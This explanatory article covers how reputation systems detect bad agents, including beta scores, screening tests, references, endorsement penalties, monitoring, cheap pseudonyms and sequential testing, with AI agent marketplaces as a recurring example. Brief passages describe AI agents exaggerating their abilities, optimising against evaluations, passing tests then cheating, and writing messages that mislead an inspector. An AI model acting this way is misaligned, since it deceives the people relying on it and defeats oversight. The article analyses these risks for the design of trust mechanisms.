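# How Reputation Systems Find Bad Agents: Screening, Learning from Outcomes and Resistance to Cheating

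## Bad agents and the two ways of finding them

A reputation system gathers reports on how agents have behaved and turns them into scores, so that other agents can decide whom to rely on. The agents may be people, companies or computer programs. Jøsang and Ismail's *The Beta Reputation System* (2002) traces the first such schemes on the Web to auction sites like eBay, and researchers have since designed others for file-sharing networks, connected vehicles and markets in which AI programs hire one another. In all these settings, one party has to hand over money, data or a task before it can see what it will get back, and the other party knows more about its own skill and intentions.

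*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a current example. A planning agent, an AI program that breaks a job into parts and delegates them, is preparing a contract review. It needs a summary of the indemnification clauses, the terms that settle who compensates whom for losses, and finds another agent in a registry that advertises this skill. The hired agent returns a clean, well-organised summary within seconds. The planning agent cannot see from outside that the hired agent runs on a smaller and cheaper model, which writes fluent legal prose but does not reliably track which party indemnifies which.

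The planning agent here is the truster, the agent that must decide whom to rely on. The hired agent is the provider, which offers a service and whose quality or honesty is in doubt. A third agent that hired the same provider last month and passes on what happened is a witness. Older research mostly places these roles in an electronic marketplace, where the truster is a buyer who pays first and the provider is a seller who is supposed to ship later but may not.

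A truster learns almost nothing by asking a provider how good it is, because language models judge their own competence poorly and every provider gains by overstating its ability. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* argues that a provider that spends money on real reliability posts the same advertisement as one that exaggerates, so it earns no premium for the expense and loses out. The truster therefore needs evidence other than the advertisement.

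### Incompetent, crudely malicious and strategic providers

An incompetent provider intends no harm but fails at a steady, high rate. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) roughly estimate this rate for eBay by asking 1,000 American online shoppers how often a purchase goes well. The average answers were 88.4% with a high-quality seller and 49.3% with a low-quality one. By these estimates, even a high-quality seller disappoints about one buyer in nine. The figures are shoppers' beliefs, so they are imprecise but still useful for comparison.

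A crudely malicious provider cheats on purpose but without a plan. The market simulation in Kerr and Cohen's *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009) contains 250 such sellers, each of which takes the money and ships nothing with probability 0.5. A strategic provider cheats when cheating is profitable, such as on an unusually large order or just before leaving the market.

Nobody can tell an incompetent provider from a crudely malicious one by outcomes alone. A provider that botches half its jobs produces the same pattern of successes and failures as one that cheats on a random half. The distinction hardly matters to a truster that only wants to avoid the next loss, but it matters for other purposes. A trial task will often expose an incompetent provider, which can do no better when someone is watching, but a cheat can do the trial honestly. A cheat also saves money on the work it skips, so it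 can prosper on fewer sales than an honest provider needs.

Bad agents can perform only slightly worse than good ones. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024), which proposes a reputation scheme for the computer-chip supply chain, simulates benign participants with a defect probability of 0.001 and malicious ones with 0.0015 or 0.002. A malicious participant therefore causes one or two defects in a thousand transactions, as does an honest participant with slightly bad luck. A few dozen outcomes are too few to tell them apart.

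Strategic providers pose a different difficulty because they do not fail at a steady rate. A provider's record is accurate, but it describes how the provider behaved while it had a reason to behave well. The same chip simulation therefore includes a group of agents that turns from benign to malicious partway through. In a poorly designed scheme, these agents can keep the high reputation they earned earlier even after they start attacking.

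### Screening and learning from outcomes

Screening means judging an agent before the results of its real work are known. The planning agent could test the summariser on a clause whose correct reading it already knows, or check which model the summariser runs on and who operates it. Group membership is another possible clue. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) cites work by the economist Steven Tadelis showing that a newcomer inherits an initial reputation from its group.

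Screening can prevent the first loss, but it examines only proxies for the work itself. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) gives two reasons why these proxies can mislead when the providers are AI agents: agents can optimise against the evaluation procedure, and competence at one kind of task does not reliably carry over to another. Screening can also reject a good provider because it fails a badly chosen test or belongs to a group with a poor reputation, and the truster that turns it away never finds out about the mistake.

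Learning from outcomes means updating an estimate of the agent after each completed interaction. This is better evidence because it concerns what the truster wants. Using the eBay shoppers' average estimates, a new seller has a 69% chance of being high-quality. One good purchase raises that to 80% and one bad purchase cuts it to 34%, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A single failure is therefore quite informative, but some buyer had to suffer it. The evidence may also come late. Buyers in Kerr and Cohen's market wait 14 days to learn whether a seller has cheated them, and an error in a contract summary might surface only when the parties have a dispute.

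In practice the two methods overlap, because a mechanism that learns from outcomes still has to give a starting score to a provider with no record. If that score is low, the mechanism also screens against all newcomers, including good ones.

### The beta reputation score

The simplest widely used way of learning from outcomes is the beta score, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in 2002. For a provider with p good and n bad outcomes on record,

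score = (p + 1) / (p + n + 2).

The formula gives the expected probability that the next outcome will be good, assuming that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence arrives. (The name comes from the beta distribution, the curve that describes which success rates remain plausible given the evidence.) The assumption is equivalent to starting each provider with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a newcomer scores 1/2. After four successes and one failure, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71, which is below the raw success rate of 0.8 because five outcomes are little evidence. Jøsang and Ismail give the example of seven successes and one failure, which scores 8/10.

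A score alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A provider with 39 successes and 15 failures also scores 0.71. The standard deviation of the underlying beta distribution measures how far the true success rate might plausibly be from the score. It is about 0.16 after five outcomes and 0.06 after 54.

The score measures direct trust if the counts come only from the truster's own dealings, and reputation if they pool the reports of many agents. Pooling means adding the counts. Suppose a truster has seen four successes and one failure, and two witnesses together report three successes and five failures. The combined record is seven successes and six failures, and the score falls from 0.71 to 8/15, or 0.53. The truster may still prefer its own experience. Jøsang illustrates the difference with the sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation", which makes sense when the speaker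 knows something about the other party that the public does not, or suspects the witnesses of lying.

A score also does not settle what to do. Jøsang separates estimating someone's reliability from deciding to depend on them, using the example of a frayed rope hanging from a third-floor window. A person would refuse to use it in a fire drill but would use it in a fire. The same distinction applies to the provider at 0.71. If the truster gains 10 from a good job and loses 20 from a bad one, hiring is worthwhile at any success probability above two thirds, so the truster should hire the provider. If the loss is 30, the threshold rises to three quarters and the truster should not hire.

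The basic formula models a provider as a weighted coin that never changes, which works well enough for incompetent and randomly cheating providers but badly for strategic ones. If a provider with 48 successes and no failures, a score of 0.98, starts to cheat every time, its score doesn't fall below two thirds until the 24th consecutive cheat. A newcomer that cheats once falls to 0.33. Jøsang and Ismail's system has optional parts that reduce this problem, including a factor that gives old feedback less weight. They also assume that no agent can change its identity, which is a large assumption on an open network.

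### Four measures of a mechanism

In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future interactions. That is a fair general standard, but four more specific measures are better because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how much harm the errors do or who is harmed.

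Detection delay is the time, or the number of interactions, between an agent's first bad act and the point when others avoid it. False exclusion is the rejection of a good provider. Hoffman and colleagues mention a typical cause, a temporary network fault. If a score depends on whether a computer forwards other users' data, such a fault can leave an honest participant with a low score and no service. Total harm to trusters is the sum of their losses. Cheaters' profit relative to honest providers is the average cheater's earnings as a percentage of the average honest provider's. Above 100%, a provider that cares only about money should cheat.

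A mechanism can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a truster who deals repeatedly with sellers matching the eBay shoppers' estimates could follow one of two rules, either dropping a seller after its first failure or forgiving a single failure.

| | Drop after one failure | Drop after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality sellers dropped within five purchases | 97% | 82% |
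| Average purchases until a low-quality seller goes | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| High-quality sellers dropped within five purchases | 46% | 11% |

The strict rule has a short detection delay, but it also rejects nearly half of the good sellers. Forgiving one failure keeps most of those sellers, but buyers then make a second bad purchase from each low-quality seller.

Waiting for repeated failures can separate misbehaving agents from honest ones much more sharply than any single check. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) offers a rough calculation for a traffic simulation in which agents report jams and a tenth of the agents misbehave. The rule removes an agent only if the check flags all three reports in a batch of three. After 45 reports, or 15 batches, it has removed 76.1% of the misbehaving agents and 1.49% of the honest ones. Both figures come from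 the formula 1 − (1 − p³)^15, where p is the chance that the check flags one report. Solving for p gives about 0.45 for misbehaving agents and 0.10 for honest ones. The check is therefore a mediocre test of a single report, but three flags in a row are about 90 times as likely from a misbehaving agent as from an honest one.

However, nearly a quarter of the misbehaving agents are still active after 45 reports. Honest agents also far outnumber misbehaving ones at the start, which raises the share of expulsions that are mistaken. Out of 1,000 agents, the rule would expel about 76 misbehaving and 13 honest ones, so roughly one expulsion in seven would be a mistake.

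Neither percentage reflects how much money is lost. A provider that does nine small jobs properly and then disappears with the payment for a very large one may have a detection delay of only one interaction, but that payment is still lost.

Kerr and Cohen found that profit can also diverge from the other measures. Sellers in their market keep 25 cents of each dollar on an honest sale and the whole dollar when they ship nothing. A seller that cheats at random half the time therefore averages 62.5 cents per dollar of sales and needs only 40% of an honest seller's sales to earn as much. Kerr and Cohen tested a model by Tran and Cohen in which every buyer learns only from its own purchases. It held the random cheaters' sales to 48.8% of the honest sellers' level, but their profit was 121.9% of the honest sellers'. Under the beta system, where buyers pooled their reports, the figures were 25.1%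 for sales and 62.9% for profit. The comparison favors pooling because every buyer in the simulation reports truthfully, and Kerr and Cohen acknowledge that a market with constant turnover is a hard test for a model based on direct trust.

### What a simulation contains

Most of the evidence on these mechanisms comes from simulations. Each has a population of trusters, groups of providers whose behaviour the experimenter fixes in advance, a rule for choosing among providers and a rule for updating their scores. Kerr and Cohen's market has 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 random cheaters and 250 sellers that follow the cheating strategy being tested. Each simulated day, a buyer needs up to five products, scores the sellers that offer them and picks the highest scorer. At intervals, newcomers replace some buyers and honest sellers, so part of what the remaining agents have learned becomes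 obsolete. A run lasts 1,000 days, but the reported results cover only the second half, so they describe the market's long-run state and exclude the losses buyers take while they are still learning.

The details vary a good deal and affect the results. In *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015), the providers come in four grades that deliver good work 90%, 70%, 30% or 10% of the time. Each of 1,000 trusters spends 15% of its time exploring, which means dealing with little-known providers partly to learn how good they are. The rest of the time, it considers only providers with a reputation above two thirds. Under the plain beta score, a newcomer would need two good outcomes to exceed two thirds, since one brings it to exactly that level, and it could get them only from trusters that were exploring. The mix of providers also matters.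 In Kerr and Cohen's market, two thirds of the sellers cheat in some way, a proportion they defend by arguing that successful cheating would attract more of it.

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses which providers are bad and can therefore measure false exclusion exactly. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* points out that this information isn't available in a deployed system.

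## Screening agents before their results are known

A screening test can admit bad agents and reject good ones, and how often it makes each mistake depends on the mix of agents that apply. Suppose 100 newcomers apply to join a market and 10 of them are bad. The test catches 90% of the bad agents and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It rejects 9 bad and 9 good agents, and admits 82, of which 1 is bad. The share of bad agents falls from 10% of applicants to 1.2% of those admitted, but half of the rejected agents are good.

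The share of rejections that are mistakes depends on how many newcomers are bad. If only 1 newcomer in 100 is bad, the same test rejects on average 0.9 bad agents and 9.9 good ones, so about 92% of the rejections are mistakes. If half the newcomers are bad, it rejects 45 bad agents and 5 good ones, so 10% of the rejections are mistakes. An operator who knows the test's error rates can estimate the share of newcomers who are bad from the share that the test flags. In the first example, where 10% of newcomers are bad, the test flags 18%, and the operator can recover the 10% by calculating (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80.

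Whether the test is worth using also depends on how much harm each mistake does. In the first example, it keeps out 9 bad agents and 9 good ones, so it is worth using only if admitting a bad agent does more harm than admitting a good one does good. With 1 bad newcomer in 100, the harm would have to be 11 times the benefit. If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, retesting the 18 flagged agents and rejecting only those that fail again keeps out about 8 bad agents and 1 good one. But the errors are often related. A good agent that failed because it misread the instructions will probably misread them again.

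### Inference from similar agents

A truster with no information about a newcomer may still have some about similar agents. A stereotype model identifies visible traits that go with good or bad behaviour, such as the company that operates an agent, and uses them to predict how a stranger will perform. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013), trusters learn these associations from past partners using regression, which fits a formula linking traits to trustworthiness.

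One way to use the prediction is to put it in place of the neutral starting point in the beta score. If *a* is the success rate that the stereotype predicts, then

score = (p + 2a) / (p + n + 2).

Setting *a* to 0.5 gives the ordinary beta score. Suppose a truster estimates from past dealings that one operator's agents have a success rate of 0.9 and another's have a rate of 0.3. Newcomers from the two operators start with those scores. After four successes and one failure each, they score 0.83 and 0.66. After 40 successes and 10 failures each, they score 0.80 and 0.78. The stereotype therefore matters most in the first few jobs, when the truster has little other evidence.

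A good provider from a poorly performing group can overcome the stereotype only if somebody hires it. If every truster turns it away at 0.3, the stereotype can persist indefinitely even though it is wrong about that provider. Bad agents can also copy traits that are easy to imitate, such as the wording of a profile, once they learn which ones trusters look for.

Burnett and colleagues found that stereotypes complement existing trust models and increase confidence in evaluations when trusters have few dealings or reports to draw on. Stereotypes also help trusters notice bias in the opinions they receive. Their agents share stereotypes with one another, so a truster can use another's opinion about a type of provider it has never met. But sharing can also spread one truster's mistaken generalisation to others.

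An operator can also write stereotypes by hand. FIRE, a trust model from 2006, includes rules that assign a role a rating between −1 and 1 and a weight for how strongly the truster believes the rule. One rule rates the quality of ordinary sellers at −0.2, slightly worse than promised, with a weight of 0.3. Another rates agents with the same owner as completely honest, with a weight of 1. Such rules work from the first day, but whoever writes them must already know the market.

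### References from earlier clients

FIRE's more important contribution to screening is certified reputation. After each job, the provider asks its client for a digitally signed rating and stores it. When a new truster makes contact, the provider hands over a selection of these ratings, much as a job applicant supplies references. The signature stops the provider from altering a rating, and the truster doesn't have to search for witnesses.

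The truster averages the references, giving recent ones more weight. In FIRE's standard settings, a rating loses half its weight every five rounds. The truster then combines this average with its own experience, witness reports and any role rules. References get a base weight of 0.5, compared with 1 for witness reports and 2 for the truster's own experience, because FIRE's designers expected providers to show only their best references.

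The designers tested the method in a simulated market of 100 providers, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Each job brought the truster a gain or loss of up to 10. They compared two groups of 500 trusters. Trusters in the first group used their own experience and witness reports, and those in the second also used references.

| Average gain per job | 1st job | 2nd | 5th | 8th | 10th |
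|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | −0.50 | −0.39 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 2.57 |
| With references | 0.71 | 2.08 | 5.02 | 5.92 | 5.89 |

The trusters with references did not lose on average, even on the first job, and reached a stable level after about eight jobs. The others were still well below that level after ten. Trusters that relied only on their own experience did worse still. They needed more than 100 jobs to reach a reasonable level, and that level was lower than the one trusters with references reached after five.

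These gains are large, but conditions in the simulated market favoured references. Everyone reported honestly, and most bad providers were consistently bad. Their average performance lay between −10 and 0 with a standard deviation of 2, so even a bad provider's best reference would usually look poor. A provider that works well half the time and cheats the other half is much harder to spot from its references. After 20 jobs it has about 10 excellent references and can leave out the rest. Its beta score would be 0.50 on the full record but 0.92 on those references alone. A truster could guard against this by asking for ratings from a run of consecutive jobs, provided someone independent counts the jobs.

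The thesis *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems* adds a measure of each reporter's credibility to FIRE to handle inaccurate witnesses and referees. This addresses false references but not selective ones, since a provider can still mislead by choosing ten truthful ratings. Lygizou and Kalles (2024) point out in *Using Deep Q-Learning to Dynamically Toggle between Push/Pull Actions in Computational Trust* that the problem grows when witnesses leave the market quickly. FIRE must then rely mainly on references, which tend to overstate quality.

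Lygizou and Kalles also work with a model in which providers screen themselves. A truster announces a job, and each provider decides whether it is competent to take it, using a weight that rises after its own successes and falls after its failures. In their earlier comparison, this model beat FIRE when the population of trusters kept changing, while FIRE coped better with turnover among providers. The first result makes sense because a provider keeps its own record even when all its trusters are new. However, the approach can only screen out incompetent providers that would rather not fail, since a cheat has no reason to decline the job.

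### Endorsers who share the blame

A referee loses nothing when a provider it praised later cheats someone else. In *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, Wu and Konstantinidis (2026) try to change this with RepuLink, a system in which established agents gain or lose reputation depending on how the agents they endorse behave.

A newcomer's starting reputation depends on who endorses it. RepuLink multiplies each endorser's reputation by the share of its endorsement that goes to the newcomer, so an endorser that backs many agents helps each of them less. It then adds up the results and multiplies the sum by the weight given to endorsements, as opposed to feedback from real dealings. For example, if an endorser with a reputation of 0.10 backs four agents equally and endorsements have a weight of one half, it adds 0.0125 (0.10 × 1/4 × 1/2) to the newcomer's reputation before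 RepuLink rescales everyone's scores.

When a provider receives bad feedback, RepuLink passes a penalty back to its endorsers. A direct endorser's penalty is

γ × (endorser's share) × (1 − e^(−βN)),

where N is the provider's total negative feedback, β sets how quickly complaints count and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the penalty at each step back along the chain. The endorser's own endorsers pay a smaller penalty, with γ² in place of γ and both shares multiplied together. Good feedback produces rewards in the same way. RepuLink also weakens endorsements of agents that attract complaints.

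Wu and Konstantinidis demonstrate the effect in a small simulation with seven agents over 30 periods. Three of the agents have the same underlying 60% rate of positive ratings. One endorses a well-behaved agent, one endorses a misbehaving agent and one endorses nobody. On a display scale where every agent starts at 0.8, the first rises to about 0.87 and the second falls to about 0.60. Bad endorsements clearly lower the endorser's score, but this makes the score harder to interpret. A truster that wants a job done has no reason to prefer the agent at 0.87, because the one at 0.60 does equally good work. A market could avoid this confusion by publishing separate scores for service and for endorsing.

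The test of how RepuLink scores newcomers uses endorsement links from Epinions, a consumer review site. Three new agents each receive endorsements from 50 existing members. The first agent's endorsers mostly have high reputations, the second's mostly average and the third's mostly low. RepuLink gives the agents high, moderate and low starting scores respectively. This confirms that the formula works as intended, but the test doesn't follow the newcomers to see whether those with better endorsers behave better, which is what a truster would most like to know.

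RepuLink also ranks members of two Bitcoin trading sites more accurately than five older systems do. The probability that it ranks a randomly chosen high-reputation member above a low-reputation one is 0.81 on one site and 0.85 on the other, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 for the best older system. Some of this accuracy comes from overlap with its own inputs, because the target ranking also counts endorsements, so the effect of changing the weights is more informative. Raising the weight on feedback from 0.1 to 0.9 and reducing the weight on endorsements increases the probability from 0.74 to 0.81 on the first site and from 0.79 to 0.85 on the second. Endorsements seem best suited to agents with no record, and the system should rely on them less as results come in.

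When Wu and Konstantinidis switched on only RepuLink's accountability penalties, most agents' ranks hardly changed, whereas rewards reordered the whole list. Colluding agents might exploit those rewards by endorsing one another and posting good feedback about one another. Wu and Konstantinidis leave resistance to attacks for future work, so a market open to strangers should not yet rely on RepuLink to stop such collusion.

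### Test tasks

A truster can screen a newcomer without third parties by giving it a task whose correct answer the truster already knows. With a test, unlike a reference, the truster sees every result, including the failures, and chooses the difficulty. However, it must pay for work that nobody needs and prepare tasks with reliable answers. Giving the newcomer small real jobs instead produces something useful but exposes the truster to losses.

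A test has to be fairly long if its tasks separate good from bad providers as well as purchases do in the eBay shoppers' estimates. A nine-task test that rejects a provider at the third failure catches 92% of the low-quality providers and rejects 8% of the high-quality ones. These rates are close to those of the test in the opening example. Screening 100 newcomers this way takes 900 tasks.

A market may need to repeat this for every kind of work. Chishti and Oyinloye warn that competence doesn't reliably carry over from one kind to another. An agent that passes nine tasks on summarising contracts has therefore shown little about its ability to negotiate them. Operators also have to keep writing new tasks, because a provider that has seen the old ones can prepare the answers. A test is most useful where answers are easy to check and a failure on real work would do serious harm.

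### Watching an agent while it works

A truster may also look at how an agent is working before the result comes in. In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), Burnett, Norman and Sycara model a provider that chooses between high and low effort and a truster that can pay to observe the choice. They were concerned with markets where agents come and go so fast that nobody builds up enough trust to hire anyone, and without hiring there is no evidence on which to build trust.

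Monitoring gives a truster information that outcomes alone don't. In their simulation, one type of provider performs at an average of 0.9 with high effort and 0.6 with low effort, while another averages 0.6 and 0.4. A truster that sees only results around 0.6 can't tell whether it has hired a capable agent that is slacking or a mediocre one that is trying hard. It should offer the capable agent a better incentive but replace the mediocre one.

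Burnett and colleagues give a rule for deciding when monitoring is worthwhile. The truster imagines one further success and one further failure at the observed level of effort, works out what its next job would be worth in each case, and compares the higher value with what hiring is worth now. Suppose a success gains 10, a failure loses 10 and the newcomer scores 0.5, so hiring it is worth 0 on average. A success would raise the score to 0.67 and the value of the next job to 3.3, so monitoring is worth 3.3 under this rule.

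This overestimates the benefit because it treats the better result as certain. Failure is just as likely and would leave the truster with nothing, so the average benefit for the next job is only about 1.7. The rule also ignores every job after that one, which has the opposite effect. In tests of the whole model, Burnett and colleagues found that combining trust with controls such as monitoring is sometimes worthwhile, even when the controls are costly.

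The monitoring model assumes that whoever pays for monitoring sees an agent's true level of effort. An inspector of language-model agents would naturally look at their messages, such as plans, partial results and reports to teammates, but these show only what the agents chose to write. The inspector may flag a careful agent for an odd phrase and miss a faulty one that writes well. Errors by the contract summariser in the earlier example would be hard to catch because its prose is fluent even when it has mixed up the parties to the contract.

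Message inspection is therefore better understood as a series of imperfect tests. If a check wrongly flags 10% of a good agent's messages, and the errors are independent, removing agents at the first flag would remove about 65% of good agents within ten messages. Suppose the check also flags half of a bad agent's messages. Removing agents only after three flags in ten messages then catches about 95% of bad agents and wrongly removes about 7% of good ones. These figures depend heavily on flags being independent from one message to the next. If the check cannot detect a certain kind of fault, checking more messages from the same agent won't reveal it.

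### Choosing a newcomer's starting score

A market has to turn whatever evidence it collects into a starting score. If accuracy is the only goal, that score should be the average success rate of newcomers. If the 100 newcomers in the first example matched the eBay shoppers' estimates, the average would be 0.84 before screening and 0.88 among the 82 admitted.

A provider gains by dropping its identity and returning under a new one whenever a newcomer's score is higher than its own. With the plain beta score, a newcomer gets 0.5, while a provider with one success and two failures gets 2/5, or 0.4. The same is true of every provider with more failures than successes. An accurate starting score of 0.84 makes the problem worse, because a provider with 15 successes and 3 failures, which scores 0.80, would gain too.

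A low starting score removes most of this gain. Suppose the market starts everyone with one imaginary success and four failures, so that a newcomer scores 0.2. The provider with one success and two failures now scores 2/8, or 0.25, so it is better off keeping its name. Only providers with more than four failures for every success still gain from re-entry. But an honest newcomer now needs eight successes in a row to score above two thirds, compared with two under the plain formula. If trusters always pick the highest scorer, the newcomer may never get a first job.

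### Why cheap names make newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask whether a cleverer rule could avoid this burden on honest newcomers. They model a large community in which newcomers replace a fraction α of the members after each period. Members meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's history, but anyone can take a new name for free.

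If names are permanent, good behaviour is easy to maintain. Members cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except those that broke the rules in the previous period. If members can change names freely, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, which would deter any rational member. But in a large community, somebody will soon break the rules by mistake or out of malice, and cooperation will collapse for everyone.

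A more robust arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. Established members cooperate with one another but sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. Let q be the probability that an established member does this when it meets a newcomer. Ignoring mistakes, a newcomer expects 1 − 2q(1 − α) in its first period and an established member expects 1 + qα, so the gap between them is q(2 − α). A member that cheats gains 1 immediately. If it is still in the community next period, which has probability 1 − α, it must start again as a newcomer and lose the gap. The dues deter cheating if

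(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) ≥ 1.

With the smallest q that satisfies this, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 when names are permanent. If a tenth of the members leave each period, established members must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer's expected payoff in its first period is then −0.05, against 1.06 for an established member. The average payoff is 0.947, so the loss is only about 5%, though it falls mostly on newcomers. The loss grows with turnover, reaching about 11% when a fifth of the members leave each period.

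Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large community with a small but persistent rate of mistakes, as long as turnover is below 30%. Established members have to be better off than newcomers, or they would gain by cheating and starting again as newcomers. Transferring value from newcomers to established members creates this difference with the least overall loss. Restricting newcomers to small deals also discourages starting again, but the overall loss is greater because nobody receives the value that newcomers lose.

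This suggests that a market designer should have newcomers work at a discount rather than leave them idle with a low score. Friedman and Resnick mention that new eBay sellers may have to accept lower prices, and that inexperienced traders of *Magic* playing cards have to send their card first. The result depends on members not knowing when they will leave. A provider that has already decided to make this job its last won't have to start again as a newcomer, so the prospect of doing so can't deter it from cheating.

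An entry fee can replace the dues without newcomers being cheated, but it is hard to set when some agents are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick imagine wealthy members who care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With 10% turnover, deterring a wealthy member from cheating for a gain of 1 takes a fee of about 111 units. A poor member expects to earn only 10 over its whole stay, so it would never join. A refundable deposit burdens honest agents less, but someone has to judge who forfeits it.

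Their preferred solution is an identity that each person can obtain only once in a given community. A trusted intermediary checks who the person is and then signs a new pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. Other members can verify that the holder has only one such name but can't learn who it is. Because members cooperate with holders of these names and refuse to trust anyone else, honest newcomers no longer face distrust until they prove themselves. The scheme needs a reliable way to tell people apart. For software agents, it would presumably have to apply to the owner, since one owner can create any number of agents.

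RepuLink handles the same problem by keeping the records of agents that leave and reconnecting those records to the agents if they return. This works only if the system can recognise a returning agent, which it can't do when agents are free to choose new names.

### Agents that pass and then cheat

Even a perfect entry test only measures how an agent performs when it enters. In one of FIRE's experiments, each provider had a 2% chance per round of switching to a different performance profile. At that rate, just over half of the providers will have switched at least once after 35 rounds, so a first-round test result will describe many of them badly. Retesting can catch a provider whose skills have declined, but it does little against one that behaved honestly until its reputation was good enough to exploit.

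An agent that can tell a test from real work can behave well during screening and badly afterwards. If 5 of the 10 bad newcomers in the earlier example recognise the test and pass it as often as good agents do, the test catches about 5 bad agents instead of 9 and still rejects 9 good ones. Of the 86 agents it admits, about 5 are bad, or 5.8%, which is nearly five times the earlier share. Harder questions don't help if these agents are competent and behave differently when nobody is checking. Message inspection has the same weakness if the agent knows which messages the inspector reads.

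Hiding tests among ordinary jobs is more promising because the provider has to treat every job as a possible test. Suppose a provider caught skimping on one job would lose future business worth 20 times what it saved. If one job in 20 is a hidden test that always detects skimping, the expected loss equals the saving. But if the provider can return under a new name after paying dues worth only twice the saving, half of its jobs would have to be tests.

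## How many outcomes it takes to identify a bad agent

A truster can estimate how many outcomes it needs to identify a bad agent that passed screening. The number depends mostly on how much worse the bad agent performs than good ones. If good providers succeed on 90% of jobs, it takes about five jobs on average to identify a provider that succeeds on half of them, and about 60 to identify one that succeeds on 80%.

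### Adding up the evidence

These figures come from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for checking manufactured goods. The truster chooses two success rates, one for a good provider and one for a bad provider. After each job, it divides the probability of the outcome under the bad provider's rate by its probability under the good provider's rate. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold.

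Suppose the two rates are 90% and 50%. A failure is five times as likely from the bad provider (0.5/0.1), so it adds ln 5, or 1.61. A success is less likely from the bad provider (0.5/0.9), so it subtracts 0.59. Let α be the share of good providers that the truster is willing to reject by mistake, and β the share of bad ones it is willing to accept. The thresholds are then

upper = ln((1 − β)/α) and lower = ln(β/(1 − α)).

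With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are ln 19 and −ln 19, or 2.94 and −2.94. If a provider's first five jobs are a success, two failures, a success and another failure, the total runs −0.59, 1.02, 2.63, 2.04, 3.65. The truster rejects the provider after the fifth job, when the total first passes 2.94. Two failures at the start would have been enough to reject it. A provider with no failures is accepted after six successes.

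Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, derives Wald's approximation that the average number of jobs in the test equals the average final total divided by the average change per job. A bad provider's total ends at the upper threshold 95% of the time and at the lower one 5%, so its average final total is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65. Each job adds an average of 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51. Dividing 2.65 by 0.51 gives an average of 5.2 jobs.

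If a bad provider succeeds 80% of the time, each failure adds only ln 2, or 0.693, to the evidence against it, and each success subtracts 0.118. The average job therefore adds 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.0444, so identifying the provider takes about 2.65/0.0444, or 60, jobs on average.

| Bad provider's success rate (good provider: 90%) | Change after a failure | Change after a success | Average jobs to reach a decision on a bad provider | Average jobs to reach a decision on a good provider |
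|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.61 | −0.59 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 70% | +1.10 | −0.25 | 17 | 23 |
| 80% | +0.69 | −0.12 | 60 | 72 |

The approximation understates the count because it assumes that the total stops exactly on a threshold, but the total usually jumps past it. In the 50% case, a single failure covers more than half the distance from zero to the upper threshold. Counting every possible sequence of outcomes gives 6.5 jobs for the bad provider and 8.6 for the good one. The extra jobs reduce both error rates to about 3%. In the 80% case, each job moves the total less, so the approximation is too low by only about a tenth.

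No other rule would identify a bad agent much faster. Coad proves that Wald's figures are a minimum for any test with the same error rates, and Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential test needs the fewest observations on average. A test that fixes the number of jobs in advance needs 13 to tell a 50% provider from a 90% one with errors of at most 5%, and about 130 to tell 80% from 90%. The sequential test needs roughly half as many in both cases because it stops early when the evidence strongly favors one answer.

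If the truster sets the test to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 90% one, the test rejects a provider with a 70% success rate only about 60% of the time. The truster should therefore set the lower rate to the highest success rate it would still want to reject, even though the test then needs more outcomes.

The right threshold also depends on the share of bad providers in the market. If 10% are bad, a provider whose total has just reached 2.94 has only a 68% chance of being bad. To be 95% sure, the truster has to raise the upper threshold to 5.14, and identifying a 50% provider then takes about 9 jobs by Wald's formula. Waiting for these few more jobs makes the truster much less likely to reject a good provider.

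The test can require impractically many transactions when defect rates differ very little. In the chip supply-chain simulation mentioned earlier, where even malicious participants rarely cause defects, Wald's formula gives about 24,000 transactions to identify a participant with 1.5 times the honest defect rate and 6,900 for one with double that rate. Only a market that pools reports from many trusters could collect that much evidence about one provider.

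### Rare and severe failures

Some agents do good work almost every time and occasionally cause a disaster. If an agent fails once in 100 tasks on average, the chance that it completes 50 tasks without a failure is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The truster should therefore expect a clean record of that length whether or not the agent is safe.

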